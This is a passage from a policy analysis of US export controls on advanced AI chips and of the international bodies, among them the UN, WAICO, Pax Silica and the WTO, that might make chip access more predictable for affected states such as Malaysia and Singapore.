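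The most useful idea in that paper for an affected state is a technical mechanism called a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. A buyer could run a chatbot on thousands of small sets but could not join them into a cluster for training a leading model. BIS set its 2025 quotas largely to prevent such clusters. If the hardware prevented them instead, a supplier state would have less reason to ration chips to whole countries. But the design is not ready for use, and it would not stop a smuggler from taking the chips to China.

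### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership but the least power. The mandate of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is to "discuss international cooperation" and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Governments held the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes all 193 UN members as taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163. That is still about four times Wassenaar's membership.

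At that session, Brookings reports, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. His call resembles the complaint about chip licences, since access that depends on one government's discretion is not locked in. The co-chairs' summary lists AI divides and infrastructure among the recurring themes, but this does not oblige anyone to act. Governments will not meet in this format again until May 2027.

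In November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A government-run pool in Jakarta would need an American licence to buy its chips, but for now a pool in Barbados would not.

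The next day Guterres told the Security Council what the framework should contain: common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to evaluate risks, and safeguards appropriate to those risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). These rules apply to AI systems and the companies that build them, so a government could follow them all and still not qualify to buy advanced chips.

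The scientific panel might help indirectly. Guterres said that it gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and the dispute over diversion has little shared evidence. If governments asked the panel to study how to measure missing chips, Malaysia and the United States could at least argue over the same method. But the panel could make little progress without American data, and the United States opposed it from the start. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

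### China's organisation

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China had just become the first to approve the agreement at home. WAICO is therefore not yet fully operating.

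Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia all joined SESEC in July, four months before BIS began requiring licences for them. The membership list is weak evidence that the American rule was punishment for joining. The rule also covered Singapore and Thailand, which were not among SESEC's 37 members, and it did not cover South Africa or Kenya, although both had joined.

WAICO's stated principles are close to Kumar's. The founders promised an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI, and any state may apply. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* quotes a Chinese institute that contrasts this openness with American export controls and says WAICO will have a fund for computing infrastructure in developing countries. President Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI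 cooperation organization* (2026).

Its actual work looks more modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention chips or export licences. A council will make the decisions, but neither that account nor SESEC's explains how it will vote, so it is hard to tell how much influence Kenya will have compared with the host.

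WAICO cannot discipline the United States, which has not joined. It could in principle discipline China, but only if its members wanted to. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will shape common standards or adopt Chinese ones.

### Pax Silica

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group the State Department started in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By that summer the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes criticism that the group is non-binding, is centred on the United States and oddly leaves out Canada and Mexico.

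The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, comes closer to addressing chip access than anything the UN has produced. Its signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" covering the whole range of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, say who grants that status, or set out what happens to a partner that loses it.

The promise soon proved to be of little use to Singapore. On 15 November 2026 the country signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the UAE and Britain. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reported that the signatories called themselves "aligned partners" and affirmed that each one's security "is strengthened by the vigilance of all". BIS released the rule requiring licences for Singapore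 the next day.

This might have been poor coordination between the State Department, which runs Pax Silica, and the officials who wrote the chip rule. It might also reflect a deliberate view that a loyal partner can still leak chips. Either way, Pax Silica membership did not protect Singapore from a new restriction.

The group could still become useful, because it contains both the main supplier and some affected states. The San Francisco Declaration proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. The State Department has separately offered up to $50 million for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify cargo records and speed trusted shipments through customs. Bureaucracy Times raises the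 question of how companies left out of the trusted group would correct an error, a problem that countries on a chip list also face.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's official Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle". That is unfair to a group with members as different as India and Qatar, but it is true that countries outside the group have no say in whom it trusts.

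### Why the United States might refuse

The United States can change a country's access to advanced AI chips within days, ask for something in return, and answer to no outside body. Limits on this power would look like a bad trade to US officials unless other governments offered something the United States does not already get.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A duty to explain a licence rule to Malaysia is much less than central control, but the administration also voted against a panel of scientists, so it would probably resist this duty too.

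The most concrete thing the United States would lose is leverage. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, the UAE committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade and accepted conditions that included removing Huawei equipment. Access to chips very likely played some part in the investment, but it shouldn't get all the credit, because the UAE announced the investment in March 2025, before the chip agreement.

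The same analysis quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden official, on the draft global rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Khan worried that officials meant to use the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". A standard limited to diversion would rule out using the controls as leverage, which gives allies a reason to want one and American negotiators a reason not to want it.

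Very few countries have $1.4 trillion to offer, though, so the United States would give up little bargaining power by promising Thailand or Kenya reasons and a hearing. It could also limit that promise to new restrictions and stay free to negotiate over special favours such as the UAE's exemptions. Saudi Arabia would then not know how to get an upgrade, but all five countries that BIS listed in November would have benefited. The United States would still lose some of the leverage it gets from the threat of a sudden downgrade.

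The objection that such rules would be too slow is weaker, because a restriction can take effect provisionally while the listed country replies. It does apply to any body that must agree before a supplier may act. Additions under Wassenaar, for example, have taken three years.

AI safety gives states a reason to refuse such rules, and it deserves more attention than American officials give it. Chips are among the few parts of AI development that a government can count and withhold. If dozens of countries had a recognised claim to them, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would find it harder to cut off supply. An emergency clause would partly address this problem. A worldwide pause would also need help from the countries that host data centres, and they would need to know what they had agreed to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says of its own scheme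 that, without clear rules, inspectors have "no way to know what counts as noncompliance".

### What the United States might gain

Affected states can mainly offer help against smuggling. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, so it depends on local customs services and police. Their work costs money, and a government has to decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

Suppose that a chip registry and extra inspectors would cost Malaysia $60 million a year, and that licence-free access is worth $200 million a year to its economy. (Both figures are invented.) If p is the probability that the United States will restore access once the controls work, Malaysia gains on average only if:

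p × 200 > 60, so p > 0.3

With a published test and a promise of review, Malaysian officials might put p at 80 or 90 percent. Without these, they have to guess, and their own experience is discouraging, since BIS listed Malaysia sixteen months after the country's permit requirement began. Threats can make doing nothing less attractive, as BIS's warning about "tolerating evasion" was meant to do, but a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to spend the $60 million.

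The calculation leaves out a government's other motives. Malaysia might fight smuggling to protect its reputation or its trade with the United States. The calculation also assumes that customs officers can stop smuggling if someone pays them enough, which may be optimistic.

### China as a supplier

The reciprocity argument is that the United States may later need to buy from other suppliers, so it should want rules that would also restrain them. China's proposal of 16 October 2026 to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, is a test case.

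The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

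An Indonesian company that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own machines could therefore need permission from Beijing for the model and from Washington for the chips. China published a draft before the final list, which is a better order than BIS followed in November. But the draft mainly distinguishes between technologies, so a government would struggle to learn from it how China will treat particular countries. CSIS found that Chinese law already allows controls aimed at single countries and at goods outside China, as well as a catch-all for exports that endanger "national interests", a term the law leaves largely undefined.

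China announced the draft three months after founding WAICO, an organisation to widen access to AI. The draft does not strictly contradict that aim, since WAICO's members promised cooperation and not a right to any particular model. Still, if WAICO's council wanted to show that non-discrimination applies to its host, it could ask China to publish the criteria for those licences.

The draft gives the United States only a weak reason to accept common rules, because American officials do not want to rely on Chinese AI and so would gain little from guaranteed access to Chinese models. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said that American-led systems must be "the global default" and complained that rivals use dependency "as a leash".

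Rare earths are a better example. American factories need them and China controls most of the supply, so the United States would gain from a rule that required criteria and review. Yet it got relief in 2025 by suspending a rule of its own, and officials may conclude that bargaining works well enough. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which have less to bargain with, have the strongest interest in rules that bind both powers. They could also apply Helberg's complaint about the leash to American chip licences.

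### Whether buyers could turn to China

Unexplained restrictions can push customers towards rival suppliers, as Woodward and Rogoyski warned, only if the rivals have something to sell.

China does not have many chips to spare. Going by Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, even if Huawei exported a quarter of its output, its foreign customers would receive less than 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia produces. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's best chips also use more energy for the same work.

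The United States has made switching risky too. On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the tiers, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could expose them to penalties. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which, as Fudan University explains, bars people from dealing in a controlled item once they know, or have reason to know, of a violation involving it. BIS believed Huawei had probably made the chips in violation of American controls. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors, and the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day.

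The threat to leave therefore has little credibility for large data centres in 2026, though it is more credible for running finished models than for training new ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in December that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, and that it published the code it uses on those chips. A foreign operator could use that code to avoid some of the work of moving away from Nvidia's software.

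A company that has rewritten its software and retrained its engineers for Huawei will not switch back as soon as the United States grants a licence. The United States might therefore lose customers slowly at first and find it hard to win them back. But an official who expects to leave office in 2029 has little reason to give up leverage now to keep customers who might not leave until a successor is in office. If Huawei solves its supply problem, the risk of buyers switching to it will become a stronger argument for predictable rules, but by then the United States may have less influence over their content.

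Chinese models are a closer substitute for American products than Chinese chips are. China Policy's summary lists Qwen and DeepSeek as freely downloadable, and a Brazilian company can run either on Nvidia hardware it already owns. Switching to these models hurts American model developers more than American chipmakers, and it gives Brazil no way to get more hardware.

### Steps that need no treaty

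The United States could make some improvements on its own. BIS could publish, by country, the licensing figures that a commenter requested in 2023. Thailand could then see whether its buyers were faring worse than India's, without any company's plans being revealed. The disclosure law that BIS cited in its reply has an exception for the national interest.

BIS could also adopt its own version of the published criteria and advance consultation that Woodward and Rogoyski recommended. It might announce that, after a new restriction, it will give the affected government written reasons within 30 days and meet that government's officials within 60. BIS's 2024 exception for quantum computers already lists controls for governments to adopt, so a checklist for chips would have a precedent.

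In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a pair of bills that would require controlled chips to verify their location. Better data on where chips go would make it harder for BIS to list a country on a vague suspicion, and harder for a careless country to deny a problem. Fudan University objects that location verification would also let American regulators trace foreign research institutions. An affected state could reasonably ask to see the data on chips in its territory in return.

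Bilateral agreements could include firmer commitments. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls. In return, the United States could accept a duty to consult Malaysia before restricting it, or immediately afterwards if consulting first risked stockpiling. The working group in the UAE agreement could discuss such questions, but only for that partnership.

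Separate deals tend to reward countries that already have influence. Each deal could limit this with a clause giving the partner any procedural right that the United States later grants to another country. If Saudi Arabia then negotiated a 60-day deadline for reconsideration, Malaysia would get it too. Trade treaties have applied similar clauses to tariffs for centuries. American negotiators might resist because they would have to extend each procedural concession to every partner, but giving notice and reasons is a much smaller concession than supplying chips.

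States could try this in Pax Silica's working groups without creating a new institution. Singapore is already a member and could ask the groups to discuss its listing first. The State Department would have to bring in the officials who wrote the rule.

Simon Lester and Inu Manak's proposed WTO committee on national security would include many more countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Setting it up would require consensus, but far less political commitment than a new treaty, because the committee could only ask questions.

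The purely American measures would last only as long as an administration wanted them to. BIS could drop a promise to give reasons as easily as it dropped the three tiers. A clause in a signed agreement is somewhat safer, because breaking it gives the other government a specific complaint and a reason to withhold its own cooperation.
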